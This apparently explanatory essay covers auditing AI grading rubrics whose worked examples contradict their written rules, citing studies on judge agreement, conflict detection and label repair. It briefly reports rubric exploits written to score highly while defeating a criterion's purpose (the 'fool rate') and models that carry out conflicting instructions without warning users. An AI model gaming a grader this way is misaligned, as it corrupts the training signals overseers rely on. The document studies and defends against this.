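Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found in *PReMISE* that graders can agree with each other when applying a rubric that is easy to exploit. They studied policy rubrics, which apply the same criteria to many questions. For each criterion, one model wrote answers intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored these answers from 0 to 10, and another model, which didn't see the scores, decided which high-scoring answers were exploits. The "fool rate" is the share of these answers that scored at least 7 and were judged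 to be exploits.

Roy and colleagues measured agreement between three judges by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Rubrics from two earlier methods had nearly the same agreement, 0.58 and 0.56, but fool rates of 33% and 52%. The rubrics with the lowest agreement, 0.32, had the lowest fool rate among the earlier methods, 30%. When Roy and colleagues rewrote some of their own criteria to close loopholes, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but alpha barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, so tracking agreement alone would have missed the improvement.

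The fool rates are approximate, because in a calibration test a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the model had identified. The exploits didn't come from faulty worked examples, but they show the same weakness in using agreement as a measure, since several judges can make the same mistake.

Disagreement between labelers is more informative than agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave the same texts and instructions to 13 language models, three trained coders and a group of crowd workers, and found that the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts as the people did. It suggests having models label first, then sending people the texts on which the models disagree.

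*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. The researchers wrote scenarios in which two reasonable values conflict and collected answers from five OpenAI models. Three LLM evaluators then checked the answers against the document. By majority vote, they judged all five answers to be failures or unclear cases in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models differed greatly, compared with 0.7% of those where the models differed little. Some of these scenarios revealed contradictions between the document's principles.

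However, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can also disagree because of differences in their training. And if every model resolves a contradiction the same way, there is no disagreement to find, as in the last row of the table above.

### Five checks and what they cost

The five checks below run roughly from least to most work, although the order can change if people do the grading instead of models. The amounts of work are illustrative and assume a rubric with 12 worked examples.

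| Check | Amount of work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grade the examples with their scores hidden | 60 gradings, with five readers | Similar comparisons have found real errors |
| Name the rule behind each score | 12 short notes | Recommended, with no direct test |
| Compare rules-only and examples-only scores | 200 gradings of 100 answers | Tests of accuracy with and without examples |
| Change one feature of an example at a time | 48 new answers, with four versions of each example | In professional use, with no separate test |
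| Remove one example at a time | 2,600 gradings of 200 answers | Related experiments only |

### Re-grade the examples with their scores hidden

The company removes the scores and notes from its worked examples, then gives the examples and the written rules to several people or models. Each reader lists every score that the rules permit. If no careful reader lists the printed score, the example directly contradicts the rules. In the Everest rubric, readers who notice the false statement will list only a 1 or a 2, which will show that the printed 4 conflicts with the rules.

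A single reader could easily miss the problem. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts reviewed rubrics for 45 financial research questions, and three of the expert-written rubrics contained an error. One included certain costs in a measure of restaurant profit that excludes them. Two analysts named the errors in that rubric and another, while the third commented only on the weighting. The analysts' task was to choose between rubrics, though, so they might have found more errors if asked to look for them.

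When independent work contradicts an official answer, the official answer is often wrong. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt the same spreadsheet tasks and used the differences between their attempts to repair the grading rubrics. AI reviewers audited 19 of the repairs and found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of those tasks. The models' attempts had already prompted a repair on each of these tasks, so the result doesn't show how often reference solutions are wrong in general.

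The reviewers also judged that four of the 19 repairs had made the rubric worse. Some repairs led the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made. The company should therefore have someone investigate a mismatch instead of automatically replacing the printed score with the majority's. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives similar advice. When a model disagrees with an official label, the label may be wrong, but the model may also have broken the task's instructions or missed an exception.

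This check can miss factual errors that none of the readers recognize. For example, if none of them knows that Everest isn't in the Karakoram range, they may all permit a high score. Having at least one reader look up every factual claim would help.

Re-grading the examples also can't reveal a skewed selection, such as one where only the long examples score well, because every printed score can still be right.

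### Name the rule behind each score

In the second check, whoever chose an example writes down which rule justifies its score. To defend the 4 in the Everest rubric, they would have to look for a rule that permits it, and would probably find the cap. This would also expose a note such as "too short for a 4", since no rule mentions a minimum length.

These notes also make later revisions safer. Suppose the company had recorded that the 4 depended on an old rule that took off one point for each false statement. When it replaced that rule with the cap, it could have found and rescored every example that relied on the old rule. *SAGE* (2026), a system that turns company guidelines into material for annotators, similarly links examples to approved rules and puts them through the same review as the rules before anyone uses them.

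This check can fail because people can find a rule to justify almost any score, as one of Lumley's essay raters did when she took a point off for a couple of spelling errors. A person defending the 4 might cite the answer's useful detail and forget the cap. The company can guard against this by asking for every rule that applies, including any that limit the score, and having a second person work out the score from that list alone.

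*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar procedure for the labels themselves, called guideline-centered annotation. Annotators receive the guidelines but not the list of possible labels, and record which guidelines apply to each text. A fixed table then converts those guidelines into labels. In a hate speech task, for example, an annotator might match a sentence to the guideline that describes derogatory statements about women, and the table would convert that guideline into the label "sexist".

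With the Everest rubric, a labeler would record that an answer contains a false statement and useful detail, and a program would apply the cap. Because the labeler never chooses a score, they couldn't copy the 4 from the worked example. The example could still make labelers more willing to overlook a small error, but the company could find such cases by searching for long answers that no one had marked as containing a false statement.

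Ruggeri and colleagues describe an earlier project on antisemitic tweets in which annotators recorded both a label and the part of the definition that applied. They warn that annotators in such a project may pick the label first and then find a guideline to match, so they recommend hiding the labels. Their proposed method would need some changes for scoring because it links each guideline to one label, while the Everest rules permit several scores for some answers and let one rule override another. The company would have to specify how the rules combine.

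A weaker check is to ask for a reason with each score. Rao and Callison-Burch require their LLM judges to explain every verdict, but they caution that a model's explanation may be a rationalization, so it can't replace human review.

### Compare rules-only scores with examples-only scores

In the third check, the same judge scores a small set of answers twice, once with only the rules and once with only the examples and the scale. This shortens the four-arm test by dropping the two arms that combine rules and examples. The company then reads the answers whose scores differ most. If the answers that score higher with the examples are nearly all long, the judge has probably inferred from the examples that length earns points, even if every example has the right score.

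*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a useful way to search for such patterns. It groups similar mismatches between a model's labels and the official ones, places each group beside cases the model labeled correctly, and asks a model what separates the two. The company could do the same with answers that the rules and the examples score differently, placing them beside answers that both score the same. But it shouldn't yet treat either set of scores as official, because it doesn't know which is wrong.

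Averages can hide most of the changes in a judge's decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry judge was slightly more accurate overall with scored examples, but about four times as many decisions changed as the net gain suggests. To find a faulty example, it helps to read the individual changes, especially those that make a score worse.

The company should also run the check with the judge that will produce the training labels, because the same examples can affect two judges differently. Huynh and colleagues gave two judges extra context and three examples for scoring word choice in student essays. They then measured how closely each judge's ranking of the essays matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 70B.

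This check works only if the set contains some conflict items. If 2% of all answers are conflict items, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

If a rubric's worked examples and written rules conflict on 2% of answers, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 68% chance of containing at most two of these conflict items, and one or two odd scores are easy to dismiss as noise. A random sample would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict item, and about 1,500 for an expected 30. Picking or writing answers that resemble the worked examples usually takes less work.

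The comparison finds places where the rules and the examples lead to different scores. Even with enough conflict items, it doesn't show what graders will do when they have the whole rubric. The full four-arm test can then measure whether the judge follows the rules or the examples.

### Change one feature of an example at a time

In the fourth check, the company writes new versions of a worked example, each with one change, and has the judge score them with the full rubric. Suppose the judge gives the company's long, flawed example a 4, the same score printed in the rubric. The table shows four changes the company could make to that example.

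| Change to the example | Scores the rules permit | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the false statement | 3, 4 or 5 | The score stays at 4, so the error may not have mattered |
| Remove most of the detail but keep the false statement | 1 or 2 | The score drops to 2, so the detail may have made up for the error |
| Repeat the same facts at greater length | 1 or 2 | The score rises to 5, so length may be earning points |
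| Replace a true fact with a second false one | 1 or 2 | The score drops to 3, so the judge may be taking off one point per error |

Each change should affect as little else as possible. Deleting the sentence about the Karakoram range removes the error but also shortens the answer, so replacing "Karakoram" with "Himalayas" would be better. Running the same version more than once would help rule out random variation.

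Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI describe how professional rubric writers check each criterion. The writer grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the LLM judge agrees. If it doesn't, the writer looks for an ambiguity in the criterion and revises the wording. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too. A second expert reviews the rubric, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreements.

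A four-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new questions. That result supports the process as a whole but doesn't show how much the editing step contributed. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, relies on expert review without the editing step.

Each finished criterion in *PRBench* went to an independent expert, who marked it "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on the criteria's validity 93.9% of the time. Reviews like this focus on the criteria, so a company that includes worked examples in its rubric would also need reviewers to compare each example with the rules.

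This check's main weakness is that the company has to guess which features matter. Varied answers from real models can suggest features that the rubric's author overlooked. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate this with an invented request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas that update when the data changes, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. The rubric gives both full marks, and its author might never have noticed the difference without seeing the two attempts side by side.

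It helps to check a rubric on attempts from more than one model. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired 30 rubrics when they used attempts from one model and 29 when they used attempts from three, but only nine rubrics were repaired both times.

### Remove one example at a time

The last check measures the influence of each worked example. The judge scores the same answers with the full rubric, then rescores them with each example removed in turn. With 12 examples there are 13 versions of the rubric, so 200 answers require 2,600 gradings. If the scores of long answers with a false statement drop from 4 to 2 only when one particular example is removed, that example is probably the cause of the higher scores.

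The check should also include two runs of the full rubric, because some judges change many of their scores even when the prompt stays the same. An example deserves attention if removing it changes more scores than rerunning the full rubric does.

A large change doesn't prove that the example is wrong. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested how well models judge whether one sentence follows from another when given no example or one. The results often depended on the example's label, especially on one dataset. With a single example, Phi-4 began giving every item the same verdict. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 matched the true mix of verdicts more closely with no example than with any single example.

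The company should check which scores moved and whether the old or new scores break a written rule. A small shift across all answers suggests that the example made the judge more generous overall, while a large shift confined to long, flawed answers suggests that the judge learned a specific wrong lesson from it.

This check can fail if two examples have the same effect, because removing either one leaves the other in place. To address this, the company can also remove groups of examples that share a feature, such as all the long ones with high scores. Removing an example also changes the order and balance of the rest, which can itself affect scores.

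The check is much harder to run with human labelers. People can't forget an example they have read, so each version of the rubric would need a new group of labelers.

### Compare the rubric's scores with people's preferences

Some developers test the whole rubric against human judgment. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses rubrics to train a model that rewrites search queries. A rubric is used for training only if it ranks good rewrites above ordinary ones, as experts do, and its scores track human ratings on examples that were not used to write it.

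This is a sensible test of whether a rubric works overall, but it could miss a rare contradiction. If conflict items decide 2% of the comparisons, the rubric's labels could be wrong on all of those and still match the experts' labels on the other 98%.

Roy and colleagues use people's preferences between pairs of answers to choose criteria. They score both answers on each criterion and drop the criterion if the preferred answer doesn't score higher often enough. This raised their judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. But the method could wrongly drop the Everest rubric's cap on false statements if people tend to prefer detailed answers and don't notice small errors. Roy and colleagues state that their method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits.

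### Ask a model to find the contradiction

It would take even less work to give a language model the whole rubric and ask whether any part contradicts another. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find contradictions in ordinary instructions. The researchers took 100 writing tasks with several requirements each and added a requirement that conflicted with an existing one. For example, an email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. People checked the conflicts and removed or rewrote ambiguous ones.

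The models had to answer yes or no to whether each instruction contained a conflict. He et al. scored them by F1, which combines the share of real conflicts that a model finds with the share of the conflicts it reports that are real. DeepSeek-R1 did best with 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 87.3%. Random guessing would score about 49%, and some small models did worse on most types of conflict.

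These scores would probably be lower for rubrics, because about half of the instructions in each test contained a conflict, while most worked examples in a real rubric are presumably fine. A model that detects 90% of bad examples and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has an F1 of 90% on an evenly split test. If 20 out of 1,000 worked examples were bad, the same model would flag 18 of them and 98 good ones, so only about 16% of the examples it flagged would be bad.

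Contradictions between different kinds of requirement were also harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two limits on length, and 74.6% when they weren't. All of these contradictions were between two written requirements. A contradiction between a rule and a worked example may be even harder to find, because the model first has to detect that the example breaks the rule.

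The models rarely mentioned a conflict unless someone asked. When told to carry out the instructions, even Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o carried out the instructions without a warning in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Because He and colleagues tested the same models on both tasks, a failure to recognize conflicts can't fully explain the missing warnings. A company should ask about contradictions in a separate prompt and not expect the judge to report them while grading.

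Asking a model to check a long document all at once may not work. Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to find inconsistencies in the entire OpenAI Model Spec. It reported 16, and human reviewers rejected all of them, often because a nearby exception resolved the conflict.

They had more success with a tool called VeriSpec, which splits the document into 405 rules and groups the related ones. For each conflict it reports, the model must describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed five. One arises when a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave the rest of the text alone, and another requires working code.

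Requiring a justification for each report made a large difference. Without it, the same groups of rules produced 221 reports, only three of them valid. The full search cost about $56, so a company could afford to repeat it after every major revision. But the test can't show how many real conflicts VeriSpec missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

VeriSpec would also need a change before it could audit the Everest rubric. Xie and colleagues look for conflicts between two rules and treat worked examples as context that may resolve them. A model working that way might take the example's printed score of 4 to mean that detail can outweigh a false statement, and report no problem. This kind of audit should require the model to test each example against the rules.

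Automatic filters in training pipelines often make only narrow checks. *SEIF* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions, discards a task only if two requirements are formally incompatible, such as asking for both one sentence and three paragraphs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checks that its regrouped rubrics include every criterion exactly once and that all weights are positive, but not whether the descriptions are true or complete. Roy and colleagues have three models check for contradictory scoring conditions, but the models check one criterion at a time, so a clash between a rule and a separate example could go unnoticed.

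### Plant a fault to test the audit

Deliberately damaging a good rubric can show whether a check works. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics. Each version had one of eight kinds of fault, such as vague wording, missing criteria or duplicate criteria. They also calculated 17 measures of each rubric's quality, such as how essential a panel of simulated experts considered its criteria.

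A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the fault in 75.0% of cases. A language model that read the rubrics, including some undamaged ones, was right in 56.7% of cases. It correctly identified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics, so it would raise many false alarms in a real audit.

The comparison favors the classifier because it didn't have to recognize undamaged rubrics and could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a company normally can't do. On the damaged rubrics alone, the language model's accuracy works out to about 61%.

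Aich and colleagues list nine kinds of fault, including badly chosen weights, but none is a contradiction between a rule and a worked example. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a somewhat different version of the list to medical benchmarks. One fault in that version is giving nearly the same score to answers of very different quality.

A company could test its own audit this way. It would start with a rubric that several experts have checked, change the score on one worked example, and see which of the five checks detect the change. It should also run the checks on the original rubric to count false alarms. Some of the planted faults should be ones that re-grading the examples would never find, such as a set of correctly scored examples in which only the long answers score well.

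## Which should be corrected, the rule or the example?

An audit can show that the Everest rubric's cap on false statements contradicts its worked example, but not which one to change. The company could rescore the example from 4 to 2, or soften the cap so that a detailed answer with a small mistake can earn a 4. Either change would make the rubric consistent, but rescoring the example would discourage a model from adding details that might be wrong, while softening the cap would reduce the penalty for including them.

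The first step is to ask whoever wrote the rubric. If that person has left or forgotten what they meant, or if several people wrote different parts, the company has to decide how much weight to give the rule and the example.

### The case for the rules

A written rule applies to answers that nobody has seen yet, and anyone can check a score against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that public rules for model behavior help people tell whether a surprising behavior is a mistake or intended, and that they force OpenAI to make any change explicit. If examples could override the rules, a reader couldn't rely on the cap without studying every example too. On this view, the company should rescore the example.

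But a rule can be clear, public and badly written. Suppose a user asks for a history of Everest expeditions and gets two excellent pages with one wrong date. Under the cap, that answer can't score higher than a single false sentence. Perhaps the rule's author was thinking only of short answers, where one false statement is a large part of the whole. Because the rule is general, this oversight would affect every long answer with an error.

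Rules also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 the company removed Model Spec guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. Rules can also contradict each other. OpenAI aims for full consistency, but Zhang and colleagues found conflicts between the Spec's principles, and following the rules can't resolve a conflict between them.

### The case for the examples

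Whoever scored an example read a whole answer and may have noticed something that the rule's author never considered. In Oregon, large groups of scoring directors meet twice a year, for three days at a time, to develop and score the state's training materials. They discuss each sample essay until they reach a consensus.

Oregon's trainers also teach raters points that aren't in the written scoring guide. For instance, an essay with no paragraph breaks can still get a 4 for organization if it is a solid 4 in every other way. A rater with only the guide might have given it a 3. If the examples contain this kind of knowledge, the company should keep the 4 and rewrite the cap to fit it.

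A score doesn't show what the scorer noticed. If the company's scorer missed the false claim about the Karakoram range, they gave the answer a 4 as if it were accurate. Oregon's directors are less likely to make this mistake than one employee choosing an example alone, because many of them discuss each paper. Even a carefully considered 4 wouldn't show whether the exception also covers two false statements or a false statement about the main point.

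Oregon itself tells raters to compare essays with the guide, so it doesn't treat its samples as a separate standard.

### Treating both as evidence

A third position is that the company should ask whether the rule or the example is more likely to be wrong, rather than favor either by default. Both are attempts to express what the author wanted, and either can fail to do so.

Suppose 2% of rules are miswritten and 5% of examples are mis-scored, and these mistakes happen independently. If a rule and an example contradict each other, there are two main possibilities:

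- The rule is wrong and the example is right: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019
- The rule is right and the example is wrong: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

The probability that the rule is at fault is:

0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049) ≈ 0.28, or 28%

The example is the more likely mistake, but the company would be wrong more than a quarter of the time if it always blamed the example. (Both could also be wrong in different ways, but at these rates that hardly changes the result.)

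Now suppose a second example, which someone else scored independently, contradicts the same rule. Either the rule is wrong and both examples are right, or the rule is right and both examples are wrong:

0.02 × 0.95² / (0.02 × 0.95² + 0.98 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.88, or 88%

A third such example would raise the probability to about 99%. Each one multiplies the odds against the rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19. An example that contains a false statement and obeys the cap divides the odds by 19, so one example of each kind would leave the probability at the original 2%. An example with no false statement doesn't count either way because it doesn't test the cap.

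The error rates are invented, and with only one contradicting example, the result depends mainly on which kind of mistake is more common. If the two rates were reversed, the probability that the rule is wrong would be 72%. If the example was older than the cap, and half of such examples had outdated scores, it would be only 2%. A company could estimate its own rates from mistakes it has corrected in earlier rubrics.

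The choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. At 28%, the company should keep the cap unless keeping a bad cap would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as softening a good one. A cap that is too strict might make a model too brief, while one that is too lenient might teach it to surround false claims with detail. If the company thinks the second problem is at least as serious, it should keep the cap and rescore the example.

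### When two examples count as one

The probability that the rule is wrong rises from 28% to 88% only if the two examples are independent. If someone made the second example by rewording the first and keeping its score of 4, any error in the first score would carry over to the second, so the probability would stay at 28%.

The company may not know whether this happened. The table shows how the probability changes with the chance that someone copied the second score from the first.

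| Chance that the second score is a copy | Probability that the rule is at fault |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 28% |

Examples scored by the same person cause a similar problem, even without any copying. Suppose the scorer has a 3% chance of misunderstanding the cap and so mis-scoring every example that tests it. Otherwise, they have a 2% chance of a careless slip on each one. The error rate for a single example is still about 5%, but now a second contradicting example raises the probability that the rule is at fault only from 28% to 38%, and a third leaves it at 38%. More examples from the same person can rule out careless slips but not a misunderstanding, so an example from someone else would be much more informative.

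If the same person wrote both the rule and the example, a misunderstanding could lead to the same mistake in both, and the two would still agree. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that either is right than it would be if different people had written them.

There are good objections to treating rules and examples as evidence. Labelers can't estimate error rates every time they score an answer, and if they tried, they would probably reach different conclusions. There may also be no single intention to discover. If several people wrote the rubric, they may never have agreed on how many points to deduct for a false statement.

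The first objection is a good reason not to leave the calculation to graders. The company can weigh the evidence once, when it repairs the rubric, and give graders a fixed instruction. If the authors never agreed, a calculation about the past can't settle the question, and the company has to decide what it wants now.

### What should a new rule say?

If the evidence counts against the cap, the company still has to find a replacement. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studied how people infer a rule from a few examples. Eight people saw one or more numbers that a hidden rule accepted, then rated how likely the rule was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

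After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for those that seemed more like 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the rule accepted only powers of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers further from the examples.

Tenenbaum explained all three patterns with one Bayesian model, so rules and similarity needn't be separate ways of thinking. The model considers 5,083 possible sets of numbers, such as the even numbers or the numbers from 15 to 24. If the examples are random picks from a set h, the chance of getting a particular series of n examples is:

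P(examples | h) = 1 / (size of h)ⁿ

A few examples can make one rule stand out from others that also fit. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, starting from 2. A random pick from the hidden set is about eight times as likely to be 16 if the set is the powers of two than if it is the even numbers. For the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800.

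With one example, many sets remain plausible, including ranges of nearby numbers. The model averages over all of them, so its predictions look like judgments of similarity. Its predictions explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a model based only on similarity and 47% for one that always chose the smallest set containing the examples.

By the same reasoning, the company can learn little about a new rule from one worked example. Suppose the cap could have one of two exceptions. The broader one would excuse any single false statement in a detailed answer, and the narrower one would excuse it only if it concerned a side point, such as Everest's mountain range. If half of the answers covered by the broader exception have their error on a side point, the company's one example favors the narrower exception by only 2 to 1. Four independent examples with errors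 on side points would favor it by 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

This calculation assumes that the examples were drawn at random from the answers that deserve a 4, but rubric writers usually choose examples deliberately. If they chose examples with errors about side points because those errors were easy to explain, the 16-to-1 figure would be too high.

Tenenbaum's model also assumes that every example is correct, so it gives a probability of zero to any set that leaves out even one. If the company applied the model directly to the Everest rubric, a single mis-scored answer would rule out the cap. The company therefore has to allow for scoring mistakes, as the 5% error rate did above.

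### How a court read a statute's examples

Courts have dealt with similar conflicts because some statutes include worked examples, called illustrations. In 1916 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British colonies, heard a case from the Straits Settlements, which included Singapore. *Mahomed Syedol Ariffin vs Yeoh Ooi Gark* (Shaw, 1916) concerned a moneylender who had sued a borrower. The borrower said he was underage when he signed three mortgages, and his late father had written a date of birth in a family record that would have made him 17 at the time.

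The court had to decide whether it could use the record as evidence. The statute allowed a dead person's statement if it related to "the existence of any relationship" by blood, marriage or adoption. A date of birth doesn't obviously fit that description. But in one of the statute's illustrations, a letter from a dead father announcing a child's birth on a given date was relevant evidence.

The lower courts decided that the illustration didn't match the rule and excluded the record. The Privy Council reversed their decision. Shaw wrote that courts have a duty to accept a statute's illustrations if they can, and should reject one for contradicting the rule only as a last resort. He found no contradiction here, because a person's relationship with their father begins on their date of birth.

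Shaw looked for a reasonable reading under which both the rule and the illustration could be right before deciding that either was wrong. He didn't rank illustrations above the rules; he noted that they aren't part of the statute's sections and left room for rejecting one in a very special case. His approach in effect assumes that illustrations are rarely wrong, which makes sense for examples that a legislature has deliberately provided.

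A company could try this with the Everest rubric by reading "false statement" as "false statement about the main point". The example's score of 4 would then be consistent with the rules. But the written rule covers any false statement, so this reading is strained, and different graders might interpret the rule in different ways. Unlike a judge applying a statute, a company can rewrite an unclear rule.

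### What AI companies say about their examples

OpenAI calls the examples in its Model Spec "interpretive aids". Most contain a short prompt, a response that follows the Spec and one that violates it. OpenAI says it keeps the number of examples small and often chooses hard prompts near an important boundary. Hard examples can clarify a rule far better than easy ones, but they are probably easier to get wrong.

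OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version of the Spec, released in October 2026, which has a new structure built around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point to the same response. Such an example is unlikely to contradict a rule, but as Mowshowitz points out, it also doesn't teach a model what to do in a difficult case.

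The Spec ranks instructions by authority so a user can't override OpenAI's most basic rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction in the Spec the authority of its section, so this ranking can't settle a conflict between a rule and an example in the same section. When instructions are inconsistent, OpenAI wants the model to consider what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply. In the current version, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should also look beyond the literal wording of OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Spec itself.

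This is closest to the third position, which treats the text as evidence of what its author meant. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as still based on rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue. Under a document like the constitution, a rule's purpose would presumably matter more than its exact wording, but that wouldn't automatically favor the example.

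When training accidentally teaches a model to act against the Spec, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec. A company repairing a rubric can likewise change either the rule or the example. But a grader needs firmer instructions, because a grader usually has to submit a score and can't ask for clarification the way a chatbot can when it is unsure what a user meant.

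### Repairing the rubric

If the example is wrong, the company should rescore it as a 2 and add a note citing the cap. It also needs a new example of a 4, because the old one was the only part of the rubric that described a 4 or 5.

If the cap is wrong, the company could replace it with a narrower rule. For instance, a false statement about the main point could cap the score at 2, while any other false statement lowers it by one point. The long Everest answer could then get a 4 if it would otherwise deserve a 5. The company should check every other example against the new rule, since some may have depended on the old one.

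The rubric should also tell graders what to do if they find another conflict, with an instruction such as "If a rule and an example disagree, follow the rule and report the answer." This is a sensible default if examples are wrong more often than rules, and graders have to infer less. A program with samples as carefully reviewed as Oregon's might reasonably tell graders to follow the example instead. Either way, the company should test the instruction on its LLM judge, since Camassa and Shiller's warning helped most models but made one much worse.

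Each label should include the version of the rubric that the grader used. For example, OpenAI's release notes say that in September 2025 the company moved the Spec's top level of rules above the system level, after the two had previously had equal authority. A grader could have correctly marked the same answer acceptable before that change and unacceptable after it. OpenAI also notes that judging older models against newer policies slightly affects its chart of how well models follow the Spec over time.

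### Regrading the old labels

Correcting the rubric doesn't correct the labels graders have already assigned. Suppose the company has 10,000 preference labels on random pairs of answers. With the mix of answers described earlier, about 1,500 pairs compare a long, flawed answer with a short, correct one. If 70% of those labels follow the faulty example, about 1,050 are wrong.

The company should try to regrade all 1,500. If it corrected only half of the wrong labels, the example-following rate would fall from 70% to 35%. In the earlier two-feature model, the reward model would then rank the short, correct answer first but still prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers 83% of the time.

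New labelers would be best for this work, because people who have read the faulty example may remember it. The company can simply rerun an LLM judge with the corrected rubric. It should also check the official scores on any answers it uses to test labelers, or it may keep penalizing the people who grade correctly. If the cap was the mistake, the labels from graders who followed it need changing.

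The company then has to retrain the reward model on the corrected labels and the policy on the new rewards. If a judge's scores served directly as the reward, there may be no preference labels to fix. The safest option is then to restore a copy of the policy from before it was trained with the faulty rubric, and train it again with the corrected rubric.
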